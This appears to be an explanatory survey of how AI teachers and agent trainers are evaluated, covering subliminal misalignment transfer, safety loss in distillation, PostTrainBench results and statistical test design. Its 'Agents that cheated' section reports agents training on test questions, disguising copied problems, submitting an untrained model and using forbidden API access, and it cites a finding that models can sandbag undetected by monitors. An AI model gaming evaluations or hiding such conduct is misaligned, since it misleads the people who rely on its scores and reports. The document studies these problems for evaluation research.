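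On the everyday prompts, students trained on their own text, scored by the teacher, became more misaligned than students trained on the teacher's filtered answers. Training on the scores makes some of the student's own tokens more likely and others less likely. Many of these small corrections can change the student's behaviour a lot, even when the training text contains no harmful sentences.

Askin and colleagues considered a simpler explanation, that the student occasionally writes something harmful and the teacher rewards it. They removed misaligned answers from the student's output before each update, keeping 80–85% of all answers. After three passes through the prompts, the students were as misaligned as those trained without the filter.

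Further experiments tested the teacher's influence separately from that of the text. When students learned a misaligned teacher's probabilities for the maths dataset's own correct solutions, 21.8% of their test answers were misaligned. In another experiment, a Qwen student learned from a teacher trained to be a bad medical tutor. On average, 52.8% of the student's answers were misaligned when that teacher had written the text, and 51.7% when the text came from a model trained to summarise sports badly. When the student instead learned from the sports model on the medical tutor's text, the figure was 12.8%. The prompts affected how much misalignment passed to the student, but the teacher largely determined where it appeared.

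These teachers were deliberately made extremely misaligned, and every student started from the same weights as its teacher. The rates also come from the best run for each method after tuning the learning rate. A teacher with a mild fault might pass on much less, and these experiments don't show how much.

### Why inspecting the data is not enough

A developer who reads the training data will catch a teacher that writes about owls or recommends dangerous medicines, but will find almost no sign of the trait in the number sequences. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a trait-bearing teacher's sequences from the control's, and it scored 0.53, where 0.50 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

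*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested data attribution, which estimates how much each part of the training data influenced what a model learned. Training on the tokens that the method ranked as least influential sometimes produced no less subliminal learning than training on a random selection.

The trait can still be recoverable from the data with the right model. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the system prompt that makes the original model best at predicting the suspicious data. In theory, no prompt can beat the one that the teacher actually had, because

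average loss = unavoidable loss + mismatch between the two prompts' predictions

and the mismatch is zero when the prompts are the same. Across four animals, the average loss was 0.516 with Qwen's default prompt and 0.410 with the true one. The search found prompts that averaged 0.437, and 18 out of 20 named the right animal. The best competing method managed 7.

With the same search, the researchers could sometimes identify the trait in data that had not visibly changed the student. Some of these hidden traits appeared when the researchers changed how the student was trained, for example by adjusting only the numbers that represent each token. A dataset that seems harmless after one student passes every test may therefore still affect another student trained differently.

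Such tools are promising, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports a method that finds and blocks transfer without hurting task performance. But the method was tested on animal preferences, which are much easier to define than misalignment. Inspection also can't replace checking the teacher, since Askin and colleagues could change the student's behavior by changing the teacher while keeping the text fixed.

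### Does good conduct pass as readily?

Askin and colleagues also ran their experiment in reverse, using an aligned teacher to train misaligned students on harmless prompts. All three methods reduced misalignment to near the original model's level. Alignment seemed to transfer more completely than misalignment had. However, the students had received extensive safety training before the researchers misaligned them, so they may have been returning to earlier behavior instead of learning something new.

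Teaching safety more directly gives less consistent results. In deliberative alignment, a reasoning teacher model receives safety rules with each request, then writes out its reasoning and a reply. A filter keeps the safe replies, and the student trains on them without seeing the rules. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested this in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* with seven teachers and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

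The larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training requests, but their students were not correspondingly safer, and some strong teachers did poorly with particular students. A developer who picked the teacher with the best safety record could therefore end up with a less safe student than a weaker teacher would have produced. Small teachers also had a drawback, since even the 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score on general tests after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters.

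Pathmanathan and Huang trace much of the remaining unsafe behaviour to the student's base model. The trained student's activations most resembled those of its base model when it gave unsafe answers. When they had each student write eight answers and chose the one whose activations least resembled the base model's, successful attacks fell by about 28% to 35% on three safety tests, though general ability also fell somewhat. The method would not have worked if the resemblance and the unsafe answers were unrelated, but this doesn't prove that behaviour retained from the base model caused those answers.

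Many students whose first answer was unsafe gave safe answers more than half the time when asked again. Conversely, if a student answers a request unsafely one time in eight, a tester who asks only once will miss it seven times out of eight.

Students can also lose good conduct they already had. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three safety-trained students on harmless instructions. They compared a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark who is speaking, with plain text. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two tests, including results for the student trained on the same data without a teacher.

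| Student and test | Before training | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat template | No teacher, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |
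| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

Distillation with the chat template made every student less safe on both tests, and always reduced safety more than distillation with plain text did. It also made the students better at following ordinary instructions, so developers have a reason to use it.

The teacher can't have been the main cause of Gemma's jump from 16% to 51%, because Gemma became just as unsafe without one (last column). The same is true of Qwen. Only Llama's result on HarmBench suggests that the teacher had a large effect, adding about 17 points with either format.

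Budathoki and colleagues tested Llama and Gemma with different templates for the teacher and student. When only the student used the chat template, successful attacks rose by no more than 2.3 points, compared with 4 to 35 points when both used it. They conclude that the student's template causes most of the harm, but the combination seems to matter more than the student's template alone. Mismatched templates may also make distillation less effective overall, weakening the transfer of both good and bad traits.

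### What to test besides the skill

A cascade evaluation has to test the student's conduct as well as the taught skill, and it has to test for more traits than the teacher is known to have. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training on one teacher's output changed the probability of 30 related answers. A teacher that loved emerald, for example, could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's trait still gained the most about a quarter of the time, compared with one time in thirty by chance, so it is sensible to test for that trait first.

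The form of the question also affects whether an inherited trait shows up. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and everyday replies. Tests of conduct therefore need open-ended requests. They should cover different kinds of task as well as different subjects, because misalignment spread more easily between subjects than between kinds of task. After learning from the bad medical tutor, the Qwen student gave misaligned answers to 45% of finance tutoring requests but 26% of requests to summarise sports.

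Comparing a trained student with the untrained one shows whether it changed. To show whether the teacher caused the change, testers also need a student trained in the same way without the teacher's influence. For a preference or a fault, that student should learn from a control teacher without the trait. For lost safety, it can be given ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, a comparison which showed that Gemma's teacher did not cause the loss. Testers should also use the system prompt and chat template that the student will have when deployed, and retest if either changes.

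The students' results may also be evidence about the teacher, and Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) used students this way in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. A result that shows no unwanted trait is harder to interpret, because a student with a different base model or training method may not reveal a trait that the next student will inherit.

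## Benchmarks that score an agent by the model it trains

An agent that runs a whole training process may not produce any lessons or worked solutions to grade. PostTrainBench, by Rank and colleagues, scores the agent entirely on the model it submits.

### How PostTrainBench works

The agent receives one of four base models (Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B) and one of seven tests to train it for. It has ten hours on a single H100 graphics processor, with internet access but no starter code, training data or suggested settings. Nobody answers its questions during the run. At the end, it submits a trained model, which the researchers score on the test. Each agent trains 28 models, one for every pairing of base model and test, which costs up to about $840 in rented processor time.

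The agent may use any method as long as it does not train on the test's questions or answers, change the evaluation script, or start from any model except the one supplied.

The rules forbid the agent from training on the test questions, but let it read them and run the evaluation script on its unfinished models as often as it wants. If it tries ten versions and submits the one with the highest score, it will tend to pick a version that happens to suit these particular questions. The final score is a little higher than the model would get on new questions of the same kind, even if the agent has followed every rule.

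To combine the seven scores into one, Rank and colleagues weight each test by how little the developers' own training improved it:

weight = 1 / (official model's score − base model's score)

The official model is the version of the base model that its developer trained to follow instructions. Both scores are averages over the four models. The researchers scale the seven weights to add up to 1.

Suppose there were only two tests. On one, the base model scores 20 and the official model 80. On the other, the scores are 10 and 30. The raw weights are 1/60 and 1/20, which become 0.25 and 0.75 when scaled to sum to 1. An agent whose models score 50 and 15 gets 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 15 = 23.75.

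This weighted score is an average PGR on a different scale. The agent closed 50% of the gap on one test and 25% on the other, for an average of 37.5%. With the same weights, the base model scores 12.5 overall and the official model 42.5, and the agent's 23.75 is 37.5% of the way between them. The weighted score and the average PGR always agree in this way because each weight cancels out the size of its test's gap. On the real benchmark, closing the whole gap on any one test adds about 6.2 points to the score.

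### What the agents achieved in March 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the agents tested in March 2026, at 23.2%, while the official models scored 51.1%. The table shows each test's weight and the average scores over the four base models, with and without solved examples in the prompt.

| Test | Weight (%) | Untrained | Untrained, with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
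| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 22.7 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22.5 | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 18.4 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 10.6 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 9.4 | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 9.0 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
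| Overall | 100 | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6 closed about 36% of the gap between the untrained and official models. Progress had been quick. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, closed only 9.9% of the gap.

But much of the gain came from teaching the models to answer in the right form. GPQA is a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%, and the untrained models scored 8.5% because they often failed to give an answer that the evaluation could read. Opus 4.6 raised their score to 25.5%, roughly the level of guessing, and this increase accounts for almost a quarter of its overall gain. Another third of the gain came from BFCL, where a model must write a request to a computer program with every value exactly right.

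Showing the base models a few solved examples, with no training, raised their overall score to 18.1%, higher than most of the agents achieved. The top agents' lead over this score depends on BFCL, the function-calling test. If we leave out BFCL and rescale the weights of the other six tests, Opus 4.6 drops to 18.9% and GPT-5.4 takes first place with 19.4%. The base models also score 19.4% when shown examples, so on these six tests combined, ten hours of training by the best agent helped them no more than a better prompt did.

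The agents nearly always used supervised fine-tuning. Only agents running on Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and only as a second stage after fine-tuning. Many agents stopped long before their ten-hour limit.

### Beating the official models on one test

Some agents trained models that scored higher on a narrow target than the developers' own versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to score 91% on the same test, compared with 84% for the official model. On GPQA, a Gemma model trained by an agent scored 33%, compared with 31% for Google's version.

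The GPQA result is weak evidence. The test has 448 questions, so two percentage points are about nine questions, and two equally good models could easily differ by that much. Rank and colleagues also chose these wins from many runs, which favours lucky results.

The wins in function calling are too large to be luck, but the comparison was uneven. Google trained Gemma to chat, reason, write code and behave safely in many languages, while the agent had to improve only one score and could let everything else get worse. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, describes the overall score as a measure of "broad post-training competence". That description fits the agent, which has to succeed at seven kinds of task, but not the students, because each of the 28 models takes only the test it was trained for. Nobody checks whether the Gemma model that does well at function calling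 can still hold a conversation, or whether it has picked up unintended traits.

### Agents that cheated

Several of the agents took easier routes to a high score than training a good model. The most common was to train on the test itself. Some loaded the test questions directly as training data, and one repeated all 448 GPQA questions ten times and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Others copied test problems into data that they labelled synthetic. Opus 4.6 once renamed the functions in copied problems, apparently to make the copying harder to notice.

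Kimi K2.5, an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot, produced only garbage in its own training attempts. It then submitted the official version of Qwen3-1.7B, which it had not trained, and wrote in its script that it was doing so.

In another case, the agent seems more likely to have forgotten a rule than to have broken it deliberately. The evaluation script needs access to OpenAI's models, and the instructions forbid agents to use that access for anything else. Two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted the restriction and changed its plans to comply. More than four hours and several failed attempts later, it used the access to generate training data anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in its context by then.

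To catch such behaviour, another AI agent, running on GPT-5.1 Codex, inspected the code from every run. It judged the training data and the models used separately, and treated unclear cases of overlap as violations. If it found cheating, the run received the base model's score. In a later round of agents, the inspections raised 23 flags against five of them. Opus 4.6 received 12 of these flags in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received none.

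Rank and colleagues see a correlation between capability and rule-breaking because the best agent also broke the rules most often. But one agent is weak evidence, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second overall, was never flagged. Their inspector may also have missed some violations and flagged some runs that broke no rules, and its error rates may have differed between agents.

The penalty also makes the scores harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 had 12 runs on HumanEval, and eight of its flags were for that test. If each flag was for a different run, two thirds of those runs were scored as if no training had taken place. Its 24.7% average on HumanEval is therefore a poor measure of how well it can train a model to write Python, because the score also depends on how willing the agent is to cheat and how often the inspector notices.

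Undetected cheating is worse, because the student's score then looks like proof of good teaching. Suppose a trained model can solve 30% of a certain kind of problem, but has memorised the answers to half the test. It will score 50% from the memorised half and 15% from the rest, for a total of 65%. The score doesn't show where the extra 35 points came from. Testing the model on new questions would, because its score would fall back to 30%.

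New questions wouldn't have caught Kimi K2.5, though, because the model it submitted was good enough to do well on any fair test. The mistake would have been to credit Kimi with training it. People can misread a high score by overestimating the student or by crediting the wrong teacher, and finding the second kind of error requires examining what the trainer did.

Low scores can also mislead, because a trainer that produces a weak student may have been able to do better. Rank and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gasteiger and colleagues at Anthropic, which showed that models can deliberately underperform in machine learning experiments without a monitoring model noticing.

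### Version 1.2 and the present standing

The organisers have since released version 1.2, which drops the function-calling test, BFCL, and keeps the other six tests with their weights in the same proportions. The agents' scores had differed most on BFCL. Agents had also been able to train on its evaluation questions by mistake, because the public copy stores them under the label "train".

*RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the official leaderboard's data as of 5 November 2026 for Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models. The harness is in brackets.

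| Trainer | Overall | AIME 2025 | GPQA | HealthBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.5 | 3.3 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 36.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Claude Code) | 53.7 | 25.3 | 37.5 | 53.9 | 81.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex CLI) | 50.8 | 21.0 | 38.4 | 43.1 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Locus) | 50.2 | 20.7 | 37.4 | 45.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (OpenCode) | 47.9 | 16.3 | 36.0 | 45.6 | 86.3 |
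| Claude Opus 5.5 (Claude Code) | 47.8 | 21.0 | 26.5 | 57.3 | 84.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Codex CLI) | 46.5 | 21.0 | 37.3 | 43.9 | 59.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Claude Code) | 46.3 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 35.0 | 80.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 39.9 | 20.3 | 37.8 | 41.0 | 36.6 |
| GLM-5.2 (Claude Code) | 39.4 | 15.6 | 34.1 | 23.9 | 74.7 |
| Kimi K3 (Claude Code) | 39.0 | 20.2 | 34.3 | 20.1 | 79.9 |
| Alibaba (official model) | 61.2 | 53.3 | 44.6 | 52.7 | 77.4 |

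Fable 5.1 closed 83% of the gap between the base model and Alibaba's official one. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 36% from March, which covered all four base models and included function calling, but the improvement is too large for those differences to explain. Given a few solved examples and no training, Qwen3-4B scored about 31% in March on these six tests with these weights. Assuming the tests have changed little, every agent in the table now exceeds that score.

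Fable 5.1's student beat the official model on three tests (HealthBench, HumanEval and creative writing). Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from competition maths, where the student scored 25.3% and the official model 53.3%.

### Are strong solvers strong trainers?

An agent clearly needs some ability to train another model well. In March, Rank and colleagues ran several models in the same harness, Claude Code. Opus 4.5 scored 17.1%. Qwen3 Max scored 7.4%, no better than the base models without further training, and its runs often ended early without producing a usable model. Among Claude models, the large Opus did much better than the smaller Sonnet and Haiku.

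GLM-4.7, MiniMax M2.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking all scored close to the untrained models, despite what Rank and colleagues describe as strong performance on other benchmarks. Newer releases also did not always score higher than older ones. GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.3 Codex slightly lower than GPT-5.1 Codex Max, although these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

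*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a model is "not just a coding problem". The agent also has to plan a series of experiments, build suitable data, keep long jobs running and remember what it has already tried. Ordinary coding tests measure few of these abilities. In PostTrainBench, agents that kept working for longer tended to score higher than others in the same harness, and a benchmark of short programming problems wouldn't show how long an agent keeps working.

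Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) needed a dependable agent for a set of training experiments in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*. They tried Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but went back to the older Opus 4.6 because the newer models either gave very different results from run to run or trained on test data.

The harness can matter as much as the model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex CLI but only 7.7% in the open-source OpenCode, which is barely above the untrained models. On the version 1.2 leaderboard, Opus 5 scored 50.2 in Locus and 39.9 in Claude Code. About half of that gap comes from HumanEval, where the student Opus 5 trained in Claude Code scored 36.59, the same as the untrained model. Runs that cheat are given the untrained model's score, but the agent may instead have failed to produce anything useful. So the quality of the two harnesses may explain less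 of the gap than it seems to.

An agent's ability to train models can vary by subject. Opus 5.5 produced the best student in the table for health advice and the worst for graduate-level science. Its student also scored 67.9% on GSM8K, over 17 points lower than any other listed agent's student. A developer who needs a maths model could pick a poor trainer by relying on either the agents' overall ranks or their own maths scores.

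The pattern is similar to the one among teachers that write solutions. Weak agents mostly fail as trainers, but among the leading agents, problem-solving ability is a poor predictor of how good their students will be.

### Agents that carry out a plan but rarely change it

The student's score shows how well a training run went, but it can't tell us why. Lim and colleagues therefore studied the logs of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. They separate an agent's strategy (the training method, the source of the data and the order of the stages) from its execution, which covers the formatting, the settings and the debugging. The agent's shortfall then has two parts:

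best possible score − agent's score = (best possible score − best score with the chosen strategy) + (best score with the chosen strategy − agent's score)

If the best strategy could score 80, the agent's chosen strategy could score 70, and the agent scores 65, then the agent lost ten points by choosing a worse strategy and five by executing it imperfectly. In practice nobody knows the first two numbers, so the formula is mainly useful for distinguishing the two kinds of failure.

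Lim and colleagues conclude that agents execute reliably. The agents find and repair faults and, on average, improve on the base model in all seven tests. But the claim of reliability needs some qualification, because only 900 of the 1,338 runs contained a command that verifiably started training the model. The other third apparently never started training.

The agents hardly ever changed strategy. Only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training attempts (2.1%) differed in method, data source or stages. Each agent also had a preferred starting method. Claude Code began with full fine-tuning in 72% of cases, while Codex CLI began with LoRA or a method that uses similarly little compute in 90%. These preferences were the same for every test and base model, so the agents can't have been choosing methods to suit the task. On AIME, nearly every student trained with the standard approach scored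 close to zero, yet no agent changed strategy in more than about a tenth of its attempts.

The researchers then tested what would make an agent change course, using Opus 4.6 as the trainer and Qwen3-1.7B as the student. They gave the agent a journal in which to record its experiments, a library of skill files about training and a second agent that examined each student and suggested improvements. With this help, the students closed an average of 75% of the gap to the official model across GSM8K, HumanEval and AIME, up from 49%. The second agent's advice contributed most to the improvement.

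But the trainer adopted none of the 21 suggestions that would have changed its strategy, though it adopted all 22 about matters such as settings and formatting. On HumanEval, the second agent kept recommending reinforcement learning, and according to the journal, fine-tuning had stopped helping. The trainer wrote a script for reinforcement learning but never ran it.

More compute didn't solve this either. On AIME, about 14 million additional reasoning tokens led to one more correct answer, which could easily have been chance.

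Human intervention had a clearer effect, at least in the middle of a run. When a person reviewed the plan before training, the agent accepted a different strategy and then stuck to it just as rigidly. For each of the three tests, the researchers also copied a run already under way and told the copy to switch to a particular alternative. All three copies produced better students than the original runs, with the largest gain, 17.44 points, on GSM8K. When told only to reconsider, the agent chose to carry on as before every time.

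Lim and colleagues conclude that the agents lack "the decision" to abandon a strategy, since they can carry out another one when told to. Their experiment is stronger evidence that the agents can switch when told to than that they lack this decision. The researchers chose when to intervene and picked an alternative they expected to help, so the copies benefited from human judgement as well as from being told to change. The trainer had ignored similar ideas from the second agent, which may mean that it treats a user's instruction differently from another program's suggestion. Each test was also run only once.

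When agents are scored by the models they train, two agents can get the same score for different reasons. One may have picked a good method for the task, while the other may use the same method for every task and have been lucky with this one. Testing them on a different task or reading their logs would reveal the difference.

### Teaching an agent to train

An agent that lacks experience with training might learn from records of other training runs. Zheng and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose, RSI-Prime, and used it to fine-tune GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 is then both a student and a trainer, and the researchers assess what it has learned by looking at the models it goes on to train.

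The dataset contains 350 complete records of agents training models, each for a different benchmark. Zheng and colleagues kept a run only if it passed PostTrainBench's checks for cheating and its student closed more than half the gap to the official model.

A successful run can still contain bad decisions, such as waiting hours for an evaluation that never started. The researchers had GLM-5.3 identify each decision in the records and rate the reasoning behind it, the choice itself and how the agent carried it out. About 7.6% of the decisions had problems. In one version of the training, the model still reads the whole record but learns to imitate only the messages whose linked decisions all passed. These messages make up about three quarters of the text.

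They tested the results on version 1.2 of PostTrainBench, with Qwen3-4B as the only base model.

| Test | Original GLM-5.3 | Trained on full records | Trained on good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 14.4 | 25.3 | 26.7 |
| Arena-Hard (writing) | 38.5 | 43.1 | 49.5 |
| GPQA | 28.9 | 32.1 | 33.9 |
| GSM8K | 83.7 | 87.7 | 89.7 |
| HealthBench | 23.6 | 47.8 | 50.2 |
| HumanEval | 79.3 | 78.7 | 83.5 |
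| Overall | 36.6 | 45.6 | 48.2 |

Training an open model on good decisions raised its overall score by 11.7 points, or 32%, and moved it from below Kimi K3 to just above Gemini 4 Argon. Nearly half the gain came from health advice.

The researchers disclose that their training records include material related to HumanEval, so the trainer had seen content from one of the tests its students would take. This leak is less direct than training the student on the answers, because the material first has to pass through the trainer. It can also explain little of the result, since HumanEval contributes only half a point to the gain and the score would still rise from 31.0 to 43.7 without it.

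Chance is a bigger concern for the comparison between the two ways of training. Zheng and colleagues ran the original GLM-5.3 three times on each test and averaged the results, but didn't do this for the retrained versions. The original's students scored anywhere from 25.8 to 52.6 on creative writing. From all of the original's repeated runs, we estimate that an overall score based on one run per test has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The gain of 11.7 points is far too large to put down to that variation, but chance could explain the 2.6-point difference between full records and good decisions if the retrained agents vary as much as the original.

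Other ways of choosing what to imitate did not improve on the full records. Skipping messages with failed commands gave a score of 45.1, and keeping only the steps that mattered most to the outcome gave 43.2. These differences may also be partly noise, but they don't suggest that simply cutting the data helps.

In the researchers' ratings, 96% of the retrained agent's decisions passed, compared with 87% for the agent trained on full records. The ratings are weaker evidence than the students' scores, because the researchers used the same kind of ratings to choose what the agent should imitate. An agent can learn to write plans that please a judge without getting better at training models. The students did improve, but they all started from Qwen3-4B, so it's unknown whether the retrained agent would improve Gemma or SmolLM3 as much.

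## How to sample recipients and read the result

To claim that a trainer helps recipients in general, a tester needs a sample of recipients and must make most decisions about that sample before seeing any results.

Suppose a company wants to publish 10,000 maths solutions written by its best model, so that customers can fine-tune small open models on them. A cascade evaluation of this plan has six steps:

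1. Fix the claim, including the comparison and the smallest gain that would matter. For example, fine-tuning on these solutions raises the maths scores of open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters by at least three points more than fine-tuning on public solutions does.
2. Define the population of recipients. Here it is the models that customers are likely to train, with a rough estimate of how many customers use each.
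3. Draw a sample from that list. Divide the list by model family and size, then pick at random within each group.
4. Run every recipient with and without the trainer's output, keeping everything else the same.
5. Test the recipients on tasks that played no part in writing or choosing the output.
6. Measure side effects on the same recipients, such as changes in safety or general ability.

Dividing the list matters because many open models are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models. A random draw from the whole list could contain five models based on Llama and none based on Gemma, and those five would probably respond alike. If small models make up a larger share of the sample than of the population, the tester should give them less weight in the average.

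Step 4 is easy to get wrong when recipients have several attempts at a task. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) had student models attempt a problem up to ten times, with comments from a teacher model after each failure. On olympiad maths, students gained 36.9 points between the first and last attempts when each had its best teacher. They gained 20.7 points by retrying with no comments and 24.7 with comments they wrote themselves, so more than half of the improvement required no teacher. The 36.9-point figure is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked each student's best teacher after seeing the results.

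Ma and colleagues' system for writing skill files shows why step 5 needs new tasks. It rewrites a file several times and keeps the version that scores best on a set of validation tasks. By the eighth round, the best version so far had raised scores on those tasks by an average of 8.1 points, while the latest version had lowered them by 3.1. Some of the 8.1 points must be luck, since a version can score best by happening to suit those particular tasks. Ma and colleagues chose the final version before testing it on other tasks.

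Measuring side effects also requires repeated runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds. Fine-tuning made every model more harmful, but harmfulness scores varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, the score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

### Reading a grid of trainers and recipients

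A company with several possible trainers can give each one's output to every recipient and arrange the gains in a grid. Here is an invented example, in points:

| | Recipient 1 | Recipient 2 | Recipient 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer A | 12 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Trainer B | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 10 | 7.5 | 2 | 6.5 |

Each gain in the grid is a sum of five parts:

gain = overall average + trainer's effect + recipient's effect + interaction + chance

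The row averages show which trainer helps most in general, and the column averages show which recipients gain most. Trainer A's average is 0.5 points above the overall average of 6.5, and Recipient 3's is 4.5 points below it. Without an interaction between trainer and recipient, we would expect A to raise Recipient 3's score by 6.5 + 0.5 − 4.5 = 2.5 points. A didn't raise it at all, so either the two are a poor match or the run was unlucky. A company that publishes one set of solutions for everybody should prefer A, but the owner of Recipient 3 should prefer B.

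One run per pair is not enough to separate the interaction from chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks scored by language models, so it repeats every measurement three times.

Cupiał and colleagues tested a much larger grid of pairings, with thirteen open models each acting as both student and teacher on four kinds of task. Depending on the task, the choice of student model explained 77.1% to 96.5% of the variation in gains, while the choice of teacher explained only 1.3% to 12.4%.

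The choice of teacher can still matter despite these figures. Cupiał and colleagues found that the gap between the best and worst teacher for a given student could be substantial, and a developer has usually already chosen a student and can change only the teacher. The students ranged from 1 to 120 billion parameters, so they were bound to differ greatly. The gains also include what each student achieved by trying again, which has nothing to do with the teacher.

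The shares look very different in a grid by Miranda and colleagues, who trained four base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on data from twelve teachers. From their published scores, we calculate that the teacher accounts for about 45% of the variation, the base model for 33%, and interaction and chance for 22%. The teacher accounts for more of the variation when students are this similar in size. The score also includes the quality of the data itself, which depends much less on the student.

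The larger grid is also a new test of whether better problem-solvers teach better. For each student, Cupiał and colleagues compared the teachers' own first-attempt scores with how well the student did under each teacher. The rank correlation averaged 0.56 for competitive programming and between 0.21 and 0.39 for the other three kinds of task. In 29% to 41% of the comparable pairs of teachers, the student did better with the lower-scoring teacher. Competence therefore helps predict how well a model teaches by feedback, but a tester who relied on it alone would often choose the worse of two teachers.

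### More recipients or more seeds?

A tester who can afford a fixed number of runs has to decide whether to spend them on new recipients or on repeating the same ones. The uncertainty in the average transfer has two sources:

variance of the average = (trainer–recipient variance / number of recipients) + (seed variance / total runs)

The trainer–recipient variance measures how much the true effect of this trainer's output differs between recipients. The seed variance measures how much one recipient's result changes from run to run. The square root of the sum is the standard error, which is roughly how far the sample average will typically be from the population average.

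Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation is 4 points between recipients and 1 point between seeds, and that the budget covers nine runs.

| Design | Calculation | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One recipient, nine seeds | √(16/1 + 1/9) | 4.0 |
| Three recipients, three seeds each | √(16/3 + 1/9) | 2.3 |
| Nine recipients, one seed each | √(16/9 + 1/9) | 1.4 |

Testing only one recipient also makes the result look more certain than it is. The nine results differ only by seed, so a tester would calculate a standard error of 1/√9, or 0.33 points. That is right for that recipient but twelve times too small for recipients in general.

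The seed variance contributes the same amount to all three designs, because they all have nine runs. So for a fixed number of runs, it is better to use more recipients, however large the seed variance is, unless a new recipient takes much more work to set up than a repeat does. It still makes sense to run a few recipients more than once, because otherwise the tester can't tell whether an odd result comes from the recipient or from chance.

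Real seed variance can be much larger than in the example. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks trying to improve the training data. They then trained one configuration three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured, and they abandoned five conclusions they had already written down.

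The standard deviation of 4.4 points is only a rough estimate because it comes from three runs, and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. But 4.4 is not unusual. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports variances of up to 18.22 over five seeds on standard language tests, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. The agents that Rank and colleagues ran three times had standard deviations of 0.8 to 4.5 points, even though each score was an average over 28 trained models.

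If the seed standard deviation in the example were 4.4 points instead of 1, the three standard errors would be 4.3, 2.7 and 2.0. Nine recipients would still be the best choice, but even they could not reliably detect a gain of three points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of seeds needed to compare two ways of training the same recipient:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

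Here n is the number of seeds for each method, σ is the seed standard deviation and Δ is the true difference. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting the difference. With σ = 4.4, detecting a difference of 6.3 points requires 11 seeds per method, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points requires 40.

Some measures can vary much more than others across the same students. All three students reasoned almost entirely in Greek, so one run would have been enough to show that. But the share of answers that ignored the requested format was 10%, 41% and 3%.

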